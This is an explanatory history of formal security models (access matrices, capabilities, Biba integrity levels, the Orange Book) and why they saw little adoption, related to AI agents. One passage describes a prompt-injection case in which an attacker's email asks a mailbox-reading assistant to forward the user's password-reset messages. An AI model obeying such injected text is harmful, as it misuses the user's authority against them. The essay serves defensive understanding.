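# Why Formal Integrity and Capability Security Models Saw Little Adoption, and What AI Agents Inherit from Them

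## Access control, integrity labels and capabilities: the basic ideas

A formal security model is a set of rules about which users and programs may read or change which data, and which programs they may run. The rules are precise enough that a designer can prove what a system that follows them will never allow. Computer scientists have worked on such models since the 1960s. The main families are capability systems, Biba's integrity levels, Clark and Wilson's rules for business transactions, mandatory access control and information-flow labels. Some protect secrecy by limiting who can learn a piece of data. Others protect integrity, which means that data and programs change only in authorised ways and are not influenced by untrusted sources.

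Most of these models worked when built, but few came into general use. In *Operating System Security*, Jaeger (2008) explains that operating systems that enforced secrecy and integrity goals saw little use because they ruled out too many applications or lacked the popular ones. Interest has revived since 2023 because of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task by choosing and calling software tools. An agent that reads strangers' email and can also send email has the kind of integrity problem the older models address. Whether the old obstacles will also stop the new defences depends on what those obstacles were, and that history is hard to follow without knowing a few terms.

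### The access matrix

Access control divides the contents of a computer into subjects, which act, and objects, which subjects act on. A subject is usually a process, meaning a running program that works for some user. Objects are files, devices, network connections and sometimes other processes. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, put the permissions into a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists what that subject may do to that object. Jaeger's textbook example, slightly shortened, looks like this:

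| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process 1 | read | read, write | read, write |
| Process 2 | nothing | read | read, write |

A real matrix is huge and mostly empty, so systems store it in pieces, either by column or by row. Storing it by column gives each file an access control list, which records the processes that may use the file and how. The list for File 2 reads "Process 1: read, write; Process 2: read". Storing it by row gives each process a list of what it may use, so Process 2 would hold "File 2: read" and "File 3: read, write". Each entry in a process's list is a capability, a reference that names an object and grants the right to use it. A program can pass a capability to another program but cannot forge one.

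Access control lists make it easy to see who can reach a given file, while capability lists do the same for how much a given program could damage. According to the introductory essay *What Are Capabilities?* (Habitat Chronicles, 2017), every mainstream operating system uses access control lists, on phones as well as desktops. Both forms hold the same table of permissions, but the choice between them matters a good deal once programs act for other people.

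### Who may change the permissions

In Lampson's scheme, the owner of an object can give any subject any kind of access to it. This is discretionary access control, and it suits people who want to share files. Its weakness is that programs can also use this discretion to grant access. Suppose Process 1 owns File 1, which holds a private cryptographic key. Jaeger notes that if Process 1 is malicious, it can grant Process 2 the right to read the key. An administrator can't rule this out in advance by inspecting the matrix, because whether a set of permissions could ever evolve into one that leaks access is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

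Under mandatory access control, administrators set a system-wide policy that ordinary users and programs cannot change. They write the policy in terms of labels, which are tags that record how trusted or how secret each piece of data or process is. Because the set of labels stays fixed, the policy can cover files and processes created after they wrote it.

Something has to enforce the policy. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written with a panel of experts for the US Air Force, described the component that does so, the reference monitor. It checks every access against the policy, and Anderson set three requirements for it:

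- nobody can tamper with it
- every access goes through it
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel then checked a commercial system, the GCOS III operating system on the HIS 635 computer, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a sort. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so some accesses went unchecked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Penetration teams had also broken into the system several times, which showed that it was open to tampering. Anderson thought similar criticism applied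 to every other system on the market.

The trusted computing base is all the software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. Ideally it contains the reference monitor and little else. In practice, Jaeger explains, it includes an entire ordinary operating system, because nothing inside such a system isolates the monitor from the rest. It also includes the login programs, which establish who the user is, and the windowing system, because cut-and-paste moves data between applications. Buyers expect conveniences like cut-and-paste, and each one adds code that someone would have to verify.

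### Labels that travel with the data

A system that uses an access matrix checks each access separately. In the table above, Process 2 may not read File 1, but Process 1 may read File 1 and write to File 3, which Process 2 may read. If Process 1 copies the contents of File 1 into File 3, Process 2 can read them, and the system has permitted every step. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning pointed out that most access-control mechanisms ignored such paths, and proposed rules for the flow itself. Enforcing such rules is called information-flow control. The system carries labels along with data as programs copy and combine it, and checks the labels before allowing an action.

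Denning's model needs a rule for where data with a given label may go, and a rule for labelling a mixture. Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, a survey of 1993, works through the smallest useful case, with two secrecy labels called high and low. Low data may flow to low or high places. High data may flow only to high places. The label on a mixture is the join of the labels on its ingredients:

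- low joined with low gives low
- low joined with high gives high
- high joined with low gives high
- high joined with high gives high.

A report that combines a hundred public figures with one secret figure is therefore secret.

Integrity labels restrict flow in the opposite direction from confidentiality labels. Biba built a model on this reversal in the 1970s. With two labels, trusted and untrusted, data may flow anywhere except from untrusted to trusted. The join of the two labels is untrusted, so adding one paragraph from a stranger to a trusted document makes the whole document untrusted.

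With more labels, some pairs have no ranking. Sandhu's example is a personnel database that holds salaries and medical records. Salary data may not flow to a place meant only for medical data, or the reverse, so neither label ranks above the other. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is a partial order. The join of the two labels is "salary and medical", the least restrictive label that both kinds of data may flow to. Only places cleared to hold both may hold the mixture. Each new category doubles the number of possible combinations, although people use few of them. Sandhu describes a military scheme with four secrecy levels and eight categories, which allows 1,024 labels, of which 21 were in use.

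A join never gives combined data a less restrictive label than any of its inputs had. If a program tries to write secret data to a public file, a system with fixed labels has to refuse. Denning also allowed labels that change with a file's contents. In that case the write succeeds, but the file becomes secret, and so does anything a program later computes from it. Over time, restrictive labels can spread through a running system until they block useful actions, a process known as label creep.

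### Why the rules need exceptions

Under noninterference, the strict form of the flow rule, nothing secret may affect anything public (secrecy), and nothing untrusted may affect anything trusted (integrity). It is attractive to prove, partly because secure components that have it combine into a secure whole. But Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, call it too restrictive for most real systems. Sabelfeld and Sands give everyday examples in *Declassification*. A statistics office may need to publish the average of secret salaries. A login program reveals something about the stored password even when it turns a user away, because the user learns that the guess was wrong.

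Systems that use flow labels therefore allow deliberate exceptions. Declassification lowers a secrecy label. Endorsement raises an integrity label, so that the system treats data as more trustworthy than its source. Cecchetti and colleagues use a password checker, which needs both, to show how they interact. The stored password is secret and trusted, while the guess comes from a stranger and is untrusted. Comparing them produces an answer that is secret and untrusted. To tell the user "yes" or "no", the program has to declassify the answer. But letting an attacker influence what gets declassified is dangerous, so the program must first endorse the guess.

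Attackers can exploit these exceptions. In the labelled languages that Cecchetti and colleagues examined, faulty or malicious code could pass in the stored password as the guess. Someone who did not know the password would then get in, and the language's automatic checks would not detect the problem. They propose forbidding programs from endorsing data that its supposed sender could not have seen. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a different attack, in which a shop's policy releases at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase and an attacker requests different digits each time until the number is complete.

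Once a system permits exceptions, noninterference no longer holds for it, so researchers have to find a weaker property that does, and this research continues. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) starts from the same problem, that real programs must declassify results and endorse inputs. Programmers must decide where each exception goes and what it may release. These decisions, together with writing and maintaining the labels, types or policies, make up a model's annotation burden.

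### The confused deputy

Capabilities address a different problem, which can arise even when every permission has been set carefully. The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes events of about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story".

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had the compiler record statistics on how customers used the programming language in a file called STAT, in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

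A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file with that name for writing. Because the compiler had its license, the operating system opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, which were lost.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse output files outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to name such files. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had a right to write there. It could refuse BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would need revising whenever another was added. The debugging output code was correct when it was written but became wrong when the staff granted the license. To notice this, they would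 have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permissions for writing the customer's output and the license for writing the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. Hardy calls a program that is tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it a confused deputy. The license is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that a program has because of who runs it or, as here, where it is installed, whether or not the current task needs it.

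Tymshare's fix was a new system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and some authorities did not involve files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing; when Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it to write statistics. The customer would supply a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without a capability for BILL could not supply it as the output file, so the compiler would not need to check anything. Hardy adds that systems built this way were usually smaller than their access-list equivalents. He had an interest in the comparison, since he worked at Key Logic, which had built one of the capability systems.

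The same idea applies to a desktop computer. In the example from Habitat Chronicles, a word processor normally runs with all of its user's permissions and could delete any of the user's files or send them to someone else. If the operating system's "open file" window gave it a capability for only the chosen document, the user would still open files the same way. The program could still ruin that document, but it could not access the user's other files.

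An AI agent can fail in the same way as Hardy's compiler. For example, an attacker might email an assistant that has access to its user's mailbox, asking it to forward the user's password-reset messages to another address. The attacker has no right to read that mailbox, but the agent does, and it may carry out the request with the user's permissions. This is prompt injection, a term Willison coined for text in data an agent reads that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. Hardy's compiler could identify which part of its input was a file name. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish one party's instructions from another's.

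### Four degrees of adoption

People who disagree about whether a security model "caught on" are often talking about different things. It helps to separate four degrees of adoption:

1. Code exists. Someone has built the model and shown it running, perhaps only in a laboratory.
2. It ships in a product. Customers receive the mechanism, though it may be switched off.
3. It is on by default. Users get the protection without asking for it, usually under a policy that the vendor wrote.
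4. Outsiders write real policies for it. Administrators and developers who did not build the mechanism write labels or permissions for their own systems and keep them up to date.

A mechanism can run on millions of machines while almost nobody outside the vendor writes a policy for it. The vendor's policy gives those machines some protection, but only against dangers the vendor anticipated. Jaeger observes that access-control policy is specific to each deployment, so administrators will often need to change it. If only a model's makers can configure it, administrators can do little except accept the supplied policy or turn it off.

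## Capability computers and operating systems, 1966 to 2005

Capabilities reached customers sooner than most formal models did. Plessey, a British electronics company, was developing a capability computer by 1969, three years after the idea appeared in print, and IBM introduced one for businesses in 1978. Buyers of these machines got the protection by default because programs used capabilities to access memory. But capability computers never became standard, and the operating systems that became popular kept their permissions in access control lists.

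### Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor

In 1966 Dennis and Van Horn of MIT described a supervisor, the core of an operating system, for computers that ran several people's programs at once. They introduced the word "capability". Their design was hypothetical, but *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's 1984 history of capability computers, shows that it included much of what later systems did.

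Each process has a list of its capabilities, called a C-list. A capability for a segment, which is a block of memory, might allow only reading, or both reading and writing. To use an object, the process gives the position of the object's capability in the list, so it cannot refer to an object that is not on the list. Under access control lists, by contrast, a program can name any object, and the system then decides whether to allow access.

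A process can start a second process, an "inferior", whose C-list begins empty. The parent uses GRANT to copy capabilities from its own C-list into the inferior's, choosing the rights that go with each copy. It can grant only what it holds itself, and it can remove an entry from the inferior's list with UNGRANT. Suppose a user wants to try a new sorting program on a file of customer records. The user's process, which can read and write the file, creates an inferior and grants it read-only access to the file and an empty segment for the result. A bug in the sorting program can then spoil the result, but it can't damage the records or anything else the user owns.

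A protected procedure lets programs cooperate even when neither can be trusted with the other's data. The program that offers a service hands out an entry capability, which lets the holder call the service but not look inside it. On each call, the supervisor starts a new process with the service's C-list plus one capability that the caller supplies. The caller cannot reach the service's private data, and the service can reach none of the caller's data except what the caller passed in.

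MIT built a small version on a PDP-1, an early minicomputer, and students used it until the mid-1970s. The system applied capabilities only to a few large resources, such as terminals, tapes and files. In 1967, a group at the University of Chicago set out to build a computer whose hardware would require a capability for every memory segment a program used. They never finished it, but several later designers used it as a model.

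### Storing capabilities so that programs cannot forge them

A conventional operating system runs in a privileged processor mode that lets it do anything. Capability systems have no such mode, so the operating system can do more than other programs only because it holds more capabilities. A program that could edit a capability as if it were an ordinary number could therefore take over the machine. Levy's *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* compares two ways to prevent this.

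Most designers kept capabilities in separate segments, which programs could not modify with ordinary data instructions. This scheme needs only one bit per segment to mark whether it holds data or capabilities. The drawback is that programmers like to mix data and pointers. A customer record might hold a name, a balance and a pointer to the customer's orders, but under this scheme the pointer has to be stored in a different segment. A compiler can hide this split from the programmer.

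The alternative is to tag memory. Each word has an extra bit, which programs cannot access, that marks it as part of a capability, so capabilities can be stored next to data. Tags alone would not have prevented forgery on IBM's System/38, where a capability filled four words. Two capabilities stored side by side made eight tagged words in a row, and a program could have presented the last half of the first and the first half of the second as a third capability. IBM prevented this by requiring every capability to start at a multiple of 16 bytes.

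In 1974 Fabry, who had worked on the Chicago machine, predicted that tagged memory would eventually win out over separate storage for capabilities, reasoning that the disadvantages of tags were only technological. Ten years later Levy found that separate storage had dominated so far, and attributed this to compilers. Designers still face the same choice. Stark notes in *All Caps* (2026) that programs can store tagged capabilities directly, but that deleting one means searching for all its copies. A C-list, which stores capabilities separately, makes deletion easy but has a fixed size.

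### From Plessey to EROS

Levy's *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts* dates the main systems by when their makers designed or introduced them:

| System | Maker | Date | Where it kept capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 250 | Plessey | 1969 | separate segments |
| CAP | University of Cambridge | 1970 | separate segments |
| Hydra | Carnegie Mellon University | 1971 | C-lists |
| System/38 | IBM | 1978 | among data, with tags |
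| iAPX 432 | Intel | 1981 | a separate part of each segment |

Plessey intended the System 250 for telephone exchanges. An exchange runs its supplier's software for years, so Plessey could change the architecture without asking customers to give up their existing programs. The machine's capabilities were 16-bit positions in a central table, which limited the system to about 65,000 segments in memory at a time. A full table took 589 kilobytes and had to stay in memory.

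CAP and Hydra were university research systems, and neither became a product. Hydra, which ran on an experimental multiprocessor computer called C.mmp, gave every object a 64-bit number and never reused one. At 100 new objects per millisecond, the numbers would have lasted nearly six million years. Hydra also let a caller lend a capability to a procedure for a single call, by withholding the right to store it anywhere that would outlast the call. In 2010 Neumann and Watson listed CAP among the projects they were drawing on for new hardware, and that work led to the CHERI processors.

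Intel's iAPX 432 did much more in hardware, with instructions for locking shared objects and for finding the program that managed an object of a given type. Levy called it and the System/38 "surely among the most complex in existence", with many chances for error and little opportunity to correct a bad design later. The 432's capabilities took only 32 bits each, but every object also needed a 16-byte entry in the mapping tables. The chip sold poorly, and Intel dropped it.

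The System/38 was the first major commercial capability system, and IBM modified the capability model to build it. Some of its capabilities carried their own access rights, as usual, but others carried none. When a program used one without rights, the machine looked them up in the user's profile. An object's owner could therefore withdraw access later by changing the profile. This partly reintroduced access control lists. Each use of such a capability also required an extra search, and a process could not always pass one to another process, because its effect depended on whose profile applied.

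IBM released the AS/400 in 1988 as the successor to the System/38. *Object Capability Model*, a personal wiki page, lists the two as one capability system. This is weak evidence that the AS/400 kept capabilities that carried their own rights, and not just the object-based design around them.

KeyKOS and EROS were instead operating systems for ordinary processors. Tymshare, the company in Hardy's story of the compiler, developed GNOSIS, which grew into KeyKOS. EROS succeeded KeyKOS, and the CapROS project set out to develop the EROS code for commercial use. Customers no longer had to buy an unusual computer, but they still needed programs that could use capabilities.

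### Deleting objects and taking access back

Programs can copy capabilities freely, which makes it hard to know when an object is no longer needed. In most capability systems, an object had holders, who came and went, but no owner. If the system deleted an object too early and gave its number to a new one, anyone with a capability for the old object could open the new one. If it never deleted anything, the disk would fill up.

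These systems needed garbage collection because they couldn't rely on counting the capabilities for each object and deleting the object when the count reached zero. If two objects held capabilities for each other, their counts would never reach zero, even when nobody else could use them. The garbage collector started from each user's main list, followed every capability it found, and deleted every object it had not reached. It had to do this while other programs were creating and copying capabilities.

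Revocation means ending someone's access to an object that continues to exist. Dennis and Van Horn's UNGRANT let a process do this to its own inferiors, but it was not a general way to recall a capability that had passed from one user to another. Levy found that only the System/38, among the systems in his history, attempted revocation. He suspected that the other systems' designers had not been very concerned about the security problems caused by how easily capabilities could be copied.

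A general method had existed since 1974, when Redell described it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain it with two programs, Alice and Bob, and an object, Carol:

1. Alice holds a capability for Carol and wants to lend Bob access. She creates two small intermediary objects, a forwarder and a revoker.
2. She gives Bob a capability for the forwarder and keeps the revoker for herself.
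3. When Bob sends the forwarder a message, it goes through the revoker to Carol. For Bob this works like having Carol herself.
4. To end the loan, Alice tells the revoker to stop. It drops its capability for Carol, and Bob's forwarder becomes useless.

If Bob has passed the forwarder to someone else, that person loses access too. The third version of CAP implemented this method. Every message takes a longer path, but KeyKOS and EROS reduced the overhead by recording where the chain of intermediaries ended.

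### Three objections and the 2003 replies

"Capability Myths Demolished" disputes the claims that capabilities are equivalent to access control lists, that they cannot confine a program, and that they cannot be revoked. Miller and his colleagues wrote it because they thought published mistakes were discouraging people from using capabilities. They were not neutral, since Miller had designed the capability language E and Shapiro had built the operating system EROS.

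The claim of equivalence comes from the access matrix, where the two methods are the columns and rows of one table. Teachers still introduce them this way, as Stanford's 2026 operating systems slides do. Miller and colleagues reply that the matrix shows permissions at one moment and leaves out how they change. They point to three differences:

- With access lists, a program names a file in one step and the system finds the authority in another, which is how Hardy's compiler became confused. A capability does both at once.
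- Someone has to write the names of users or programs into an access list, so administrators keep those names few and stable, and in practice use whole user accounts. A capability system can treat each running copy of a program separately.
- The right to change one entry in an access list usually comes with the right to change the entire list. In a capability system, each program manages the capabilities it holds.

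These replies differ in strength. Miller and colleagues mark only the separation of names from authority as unavoidable for access lists, and describe the other two as true "in practice". They acknowledge that Lampson's original scheme allowed individual processes as subjects. The equivalence therefore holds for who may do what at a given moment, but not for how programs behave when they act for other people.

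In 1984, Boebert made the best-known argument about confinement. His example has two secrecy levels, and programs at the high level may not write to the low one. Alice works at the low level and has a capability to write to a low memory segment. She stores a copy of that capability in the segment. Bob works at the high level and may read low data, so he gets the capability from the segment. He can now copy secrets into the low segment, where Alice can read them.

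The attack works only if a program can send a capability wherever it can send data. Most capability systems kept capabilities separate from data, so a designer could let Bob read low data but not low capabilities, and he would never obtain Alice's capability. Researchers later formally verified that systems with such separate controls can enforce confinement. Boebert's argument does hold for systems such as Amoeba, a distributed operating system, in which a capability is just a string of bits that works like a password.

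*Operating System Structures to Support Security and Reliable Software* (Linden, 1976), a survey for the US National Bureau of Standards, describes a different difficulty. Even if Alice cannot give Bob her capability, she can offer to use it on his behalf. Preventing that requires either trusting Alice or cutting all communication between them. Miller and colleagues do not really disagree, since they consider a group of programs confined when no chain of capabilities connects it to anything outside. KeyKOS showed that an operating system can set up such groups, but somebody has to hand out the first capabilities correctly. Linden warned that a small mistake in that step could have unpredictable effects, and that checking it afterwards would be hard because capabilities would be spread all over the system.

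Miller and colleagues concede that a revoker does not literally take away Bob's capability, but only makes it useless. Alice must also plan for revocation, because she cannot insert a revoker after giving Bob a direct capability for Carol. An administrator with an access list can delete Bob's name at any time without having planned for it. Designers can build revocation into capability systems, contrary to the objection, but access lists make it more convenient.

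Much of this quarrel arose because people used "capability" to mean different things. Miller and colleagues distinguished capabilities that work like keys, which any holder can copy and give to anyone, from object capabilities, which a program can pass only to something it already has a capability to reach. The objections about confinement and revocation are both correct for capabilities that work like keys.

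Researchers still have not settled the field's terms. In March 2026 Karp, in *Comparing capability systems*, asked a mailing list what kinds of capability system there were, so that he could list the pros and cons of each. *SoK: Capability Operating Systems*, a systematic review by Mauthe, Ackermann and Bugiel (2026), found that after six decades there was still no systematic way to compare these operating systems and no consensus on what capabilities are for. The review supplies a definition and a set of characteristics, and applies them to the seminal systems to produce a taxonomy of basic design approaches. It lists creating a pure object-capability system as an open challenge, although Miller and colleagues had already classed CAP, Hydra, KeyKOS and EROS as such systems.

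### Why capability systems stayed rare

Speed is the usual explanation for the low adoption of capability systems, and capabilities did slow machines down. To reach a piece of data, the machine had to consult a capability and then one or more mapping tables. Calling a protected procedure took about as long as switching between processes on a conventional machine, which could discourage programmers from writing the small, separate modules that the design was meant to encourage. Capabilities also took up space, at 16 bytes each on the System/38.

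Levy blamed the poor performance of many early systems on quirks of individual designs or on unsuitable hardware. He saw "probably no inherent reason" for a capability machine to be slower, because conventional computers also used tables and relied on fast caches to hide the delay. Slow capability hardware cannot explain why KeyKOS and EROS remained rare, since they ran on ordinary processors.

Existing software was the bigger obstacle. Linden saw this in 1976, when most of the machines in the table were new or did not yet exist. He thought inertia had replaced basic research as the most important problem. Customers had invested too much in their programs to accept a large system that could not run them, and changing how a computer addresses memory "inevitably" produces a substantially different computer. Customers would need a strong economic reason to switch. Linden believed capabilities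 would provide one by making software cheaper to develop, but hard evidence of this would be very difficult to get without first building a complete system.

Linden proposed having the new system imitate the old one so that old programs would still run, but only programs written for capabilities get the full benefit of the new system. A program written for access lists is designed to open any file by name with all of its user's permissions. An imitation that can run it has to supply those names and permissions, so the program can do as much damage within the imitation as before.

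The spread of Unix made the problem worse by building the same reliance on ambient authority into a very large body of software, though Linden's date shows that Unix did not create the problem. Each new program written this way was one more that a capability system had to imitate or do without. *Foundations of scientific research*, a general textbook of 2012, offers a similar explanation from the seller's side: access lists may have looked like a "quick fix" that did not require redesigning the operating system and the hardware.

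Levy expected the fate of capability machines to depend on object-based programming, in which programmers build software from self-contained objects. If it succeeded, he thought, the machines that supported it directly might too. Object-based programming did become common, but through languages such as C++ and Java on conventional processors. Programmers could therefore work in the style that capability hardware was supposed to make attractive without buying the hardware.

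On most capability systems, it is hard to see who has access to what. This is a more serious objection than the claims about confinement and revocation, and Miller and colleagues' replies do not remove it. An access list shows at once who can read a payroll file, but on most capability systems, finding out requires searching every C-list on the machine. Levy listed this among the reasons it was still an open question whether anyone could build a secure system from capabilities.

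The System/38 addressed this problem by keeping some rights in user profiles, and Linden suggested making users fetch all their long-term capabilities from a central directory, where an administrator could inspect them. Both remedies bring back some of the central record-keeping of access lists. Because designers could fix the problem with moderate drawbacks, it probably limited adoption less than the lack of software did.

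Capabilities fared better where old programs did not have to change. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a number it uses for all further reading and writing. One process can pass a descriptor to another, and Miller and colleagues consider descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities. According to Petrenko (2026), capabilities are widely adopted for controlling access to kernels' internal objects, in both mainstream and research operating systems. Later projects, including seL4, Capsicum and Fuchsia, could build on this narrower success.

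## Biba's integrity levels and the military market, 1975 to the 1990s

While the designers of capability systems looked for customers, the US military was paying for protection based on classification levels. It had classified documents as confidential, secret or top secret since before it had computers, and by the late 1960s it wanted people with different clearances to share one machine. No existing system could reliably keep their information separate. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that the Anderson panel estimated the resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year. Models based on levels therefore started with a wealthy customer that said it needed them.

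### From secrecy levels to integrity levels

The Air Force paid MITRE, a non-profit research company, to work out what a secure computer would have to guarantee. According to a summary by CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, David Bell later said in a talk that his assignment was to produce a mathematical model of computer security, with no other details. He had to define security first. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, published the first results, and the model that grew out of them has two main rules:

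- A process may read data only at or below its own secrecy level ("no read up").
- A process may write data only at or above its own secrecy level ("no write down").

The write rule guards against Trojan horses, programs that appear useful but do something harmful. If an officer with a secret clearance runs one, it can read secret files but can't copy them into an unclassified file for its author to collect.

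In 1975 Ken Biba, also at MITRE, reversed these rules to protect integrity. Let i(s) be the integrity level of a subject s, usually a running program, and i(o) the level of an object o, such as a file. A higher number means more trusted. Ray (2018), in *Mandatory Access Control for Integrity*, gives the read and write rules of Biba's strict integrity policy, and lecture slides from Purdue University give the rule for one program running another:

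- Read: s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o).
- Write: s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).
- Invocation: s₁ may run s₂ only if i(s₂) ≤ i(s₁).

The invocation rule stops an untrusted program from getting a trusted one to act for it. The rule would have protected Tymshare's billing records from the compiler, but it would also have stopped customers from running the compiler unless the staff lowered it to the customers' level. At that level, the compiler could not have written its own statistics file.

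Biba also described more permissive policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a process may read any object, but its level then drops to the object's level if that is lower, and the write rule applies to the new level. An audit variant also lets a process write to any object, and lowers the object's level to the process's level if that is lower. The labels then record what untrusted data may have affected. Under the ring policy, levels never change and any process may read anything, but the write and invocation rules still hold.

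Designers can use the ring policy if they trust programs to read bad input and still produce good output. If they think bad input may corrupt the programs, they need the strict or low-water mark policy.

A system can enforce both secrecy and integrity by giving every process and file one label for secrecy and another for integrity. A process may then read a file only if its secrecy level is at least as high as the file's and its integrity level is no higher than the file's. Ray points out that if one label serves both purposes, the rules conflict and no data can move between levels.

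### An administrator reads a downloaded file

Suppose a computer has three integrity levels: 3 for the operating system, 2 for users' documents and 1 for anything from the internet. An administrator's process starts at level 3 and tries four things in order:

1. It reads the system's configuration file (level 3).
2. It reads a downloaded file (level 1).
3. It updates the configuration file (level 3).
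4. It saves some notes in a user's document (level 2).

| Policy | 1. Read configuration | 2. Read download | 3. Update configuration | 4. Save notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | allowed | refused | allowed | allowed |
| Low-water mark | allowed | allowed, process drops to 1 | refused | refused |
| Low-water mark, audit variant | allowed | allowed, process drops to 1 | allowed, file drops to 1 | allowed, document drops to 1 |
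| Ring | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Under the low-water mark policy, the administrator can no longer update the system because the process has read one untrusted file. The process can't run a level 3 update program instead, because the invocation rule forbids a level 1 process from doing so. The administrator has to start a new process and not open the download in it. The system refuses the update at step 3 because of what happened at step 2, so the administrator may not see the connection. Some defences for AI agents use the same rule, with an email or web page in place of the download.

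Strict integrity refuses the read, which is easier to understand, but then no downloaded update can reach the operating system unless someone endorses it by raising its label. The ring policy allows all four steps, so if the download exploits a bug in the program that reads it, the attacker can rewrite the configuration. The audit variant also allows the update, but label creep starts because any level 3 process that later reads the configuration file drops to level 1 as well.

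The military had already seen how users react to labels that change as they work. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* describes ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of 1967 and 1968 that the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War. Its high-water mark rule, the equivalent for secrecy, gave a new file the combined restrictions of every file its author had opened in that session. Users would create or change a file, close it, and find that they could not open it again. The list of people allowed to use a new file also shrank, often to one person.

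### The Orange Book

In 1981 the Department of Defense set up a Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency. The department's special-purpose systems had become expensive to buy and hard to maintain, so it wanted manufacturers to build security into the products they sold to everyone. The Center would evaluate these products free of charge and publish a list of the results. Its criteria came out in 1983 in a bright orange cover, which gave them the name Orange Book. They had seven classes:

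| Class | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| D | none; for systems that fail to reach a higher class |
| C1, C2 | discretionary access control; C2 adds auditing of what each user does |
| B1, B2, B3 | mandatory access control using labels, with increasingly careful design |
| A1 | everything in B3, plus formal proof that the design satisfies the security model |

Early drafts had a class A2, for systems whose program code had been proved correct, but the final version left it out as beyond the state of the art. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate that a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and that probably fewer than 200 people had the training. DEC's security kernel for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 statements. At that rate, one specialist working 250 days a year would have needed 33 to 100 years to verify it.

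The labels in the B classes represented secrecy levels. MITRE had modelled integrity too, but MacKenzie and Pottinger found that it was never as prominent a military concern as confidentiality. A manufacturer could reach A1 without enforcing any of Biba's rules, so the evaluation scheme gave manufacturers no reason to add them.

Capability systems did not fit the criteria well either. Schaefer, who was the Center's chief scientist and helped write the Orange Book, recalls that a team evaluating Tymshare's GNOSIS could not settle what counted as a secure state or how the system would reach one. Schaefer then asked Boebert to write the paper arguing that pure capability systems could not confine secrets.

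### Evaluation times and sales

Only two operating systems had reached the upper classes (B2 or above) by 1990, according to Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history with contributions from many participants.

| System | Maker | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMP | Honeywell | A1, 1985 | fewer than 30 sold; never broke even |
| Multics | Honeywell | B2, 1985 | cancelled in June 1986 |
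| Blacker, a set of network security devices | System Development Corporation | A1, 1991 | evaluation took five years |
| VAX security kernel | DEC | none | cancelled after field tests |

Multics should have been easy to evaluate, because the B2 requirements were written with it in mind, but the evaluation still took from December 1982 to September 1985. During six months of attacks, the evaluators listed 106 possible flaws, investigated 84 and confirmed 70. Attackers could not have exploited most of these, but five would have let a logged-in user take over the whole system. All were programming mistakes, which Honeywell could correct without changing the design. Multics also lacked some required features, such as a record of successful accesses to files.

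Bell was working at the National Security Agency when a manager asked him to check how Multics related to the Bell-LaPadula model. He reported that nothing linked the design documents to the model they cited, and he wrote the cross-reference himself, which the designers then corrected. Van Vleck's history still lists the total cost of the evaluation as an open question.

DEC conceived its VAX kernel in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full outside testing began only in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slow and expensive next to DEC's newer machines. Potential customers complained that the kernel did not support Ethernet, and many customers had moved from time-sharing to workstations. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the kernel because he did not think enough people would buy it, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Export controls on the top two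 classes would have made it hard to sell even to close NATO allies.

Honeywell drew a similar conclusion when it planned a version of SCOMP for newer hardware. Its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3. The company stopped its formal verification work and aimed for B3.

### What happened to Biba's rules

DEC built Biba's model into the VAX kernel, but according to Lipner nobody ever used it. SCOMP's operating system, STOP, lasted longer. In 2010 BAE Systems still sold it on Intel hardware as the XTS-400, which enforces Biba's integrity levels alongside secrecy levels. The XTS-400 remained a specialised product for governments.

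FreeBSD, a free Unix-like operating system, has included a Biba module since version 5.0. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the work. The *mac_biba* manual page in CheriBSD, a FreeBSD variant for CHERI processors, describes strict integrity with grades from 0 to 65,535 and up to 256 additional categories. Administrators have to load the module or compile it into the system. FreeBSD also has a low-water mark module, LOMAC. Both modules remain at the second degree of adoption, shipped but off by default.

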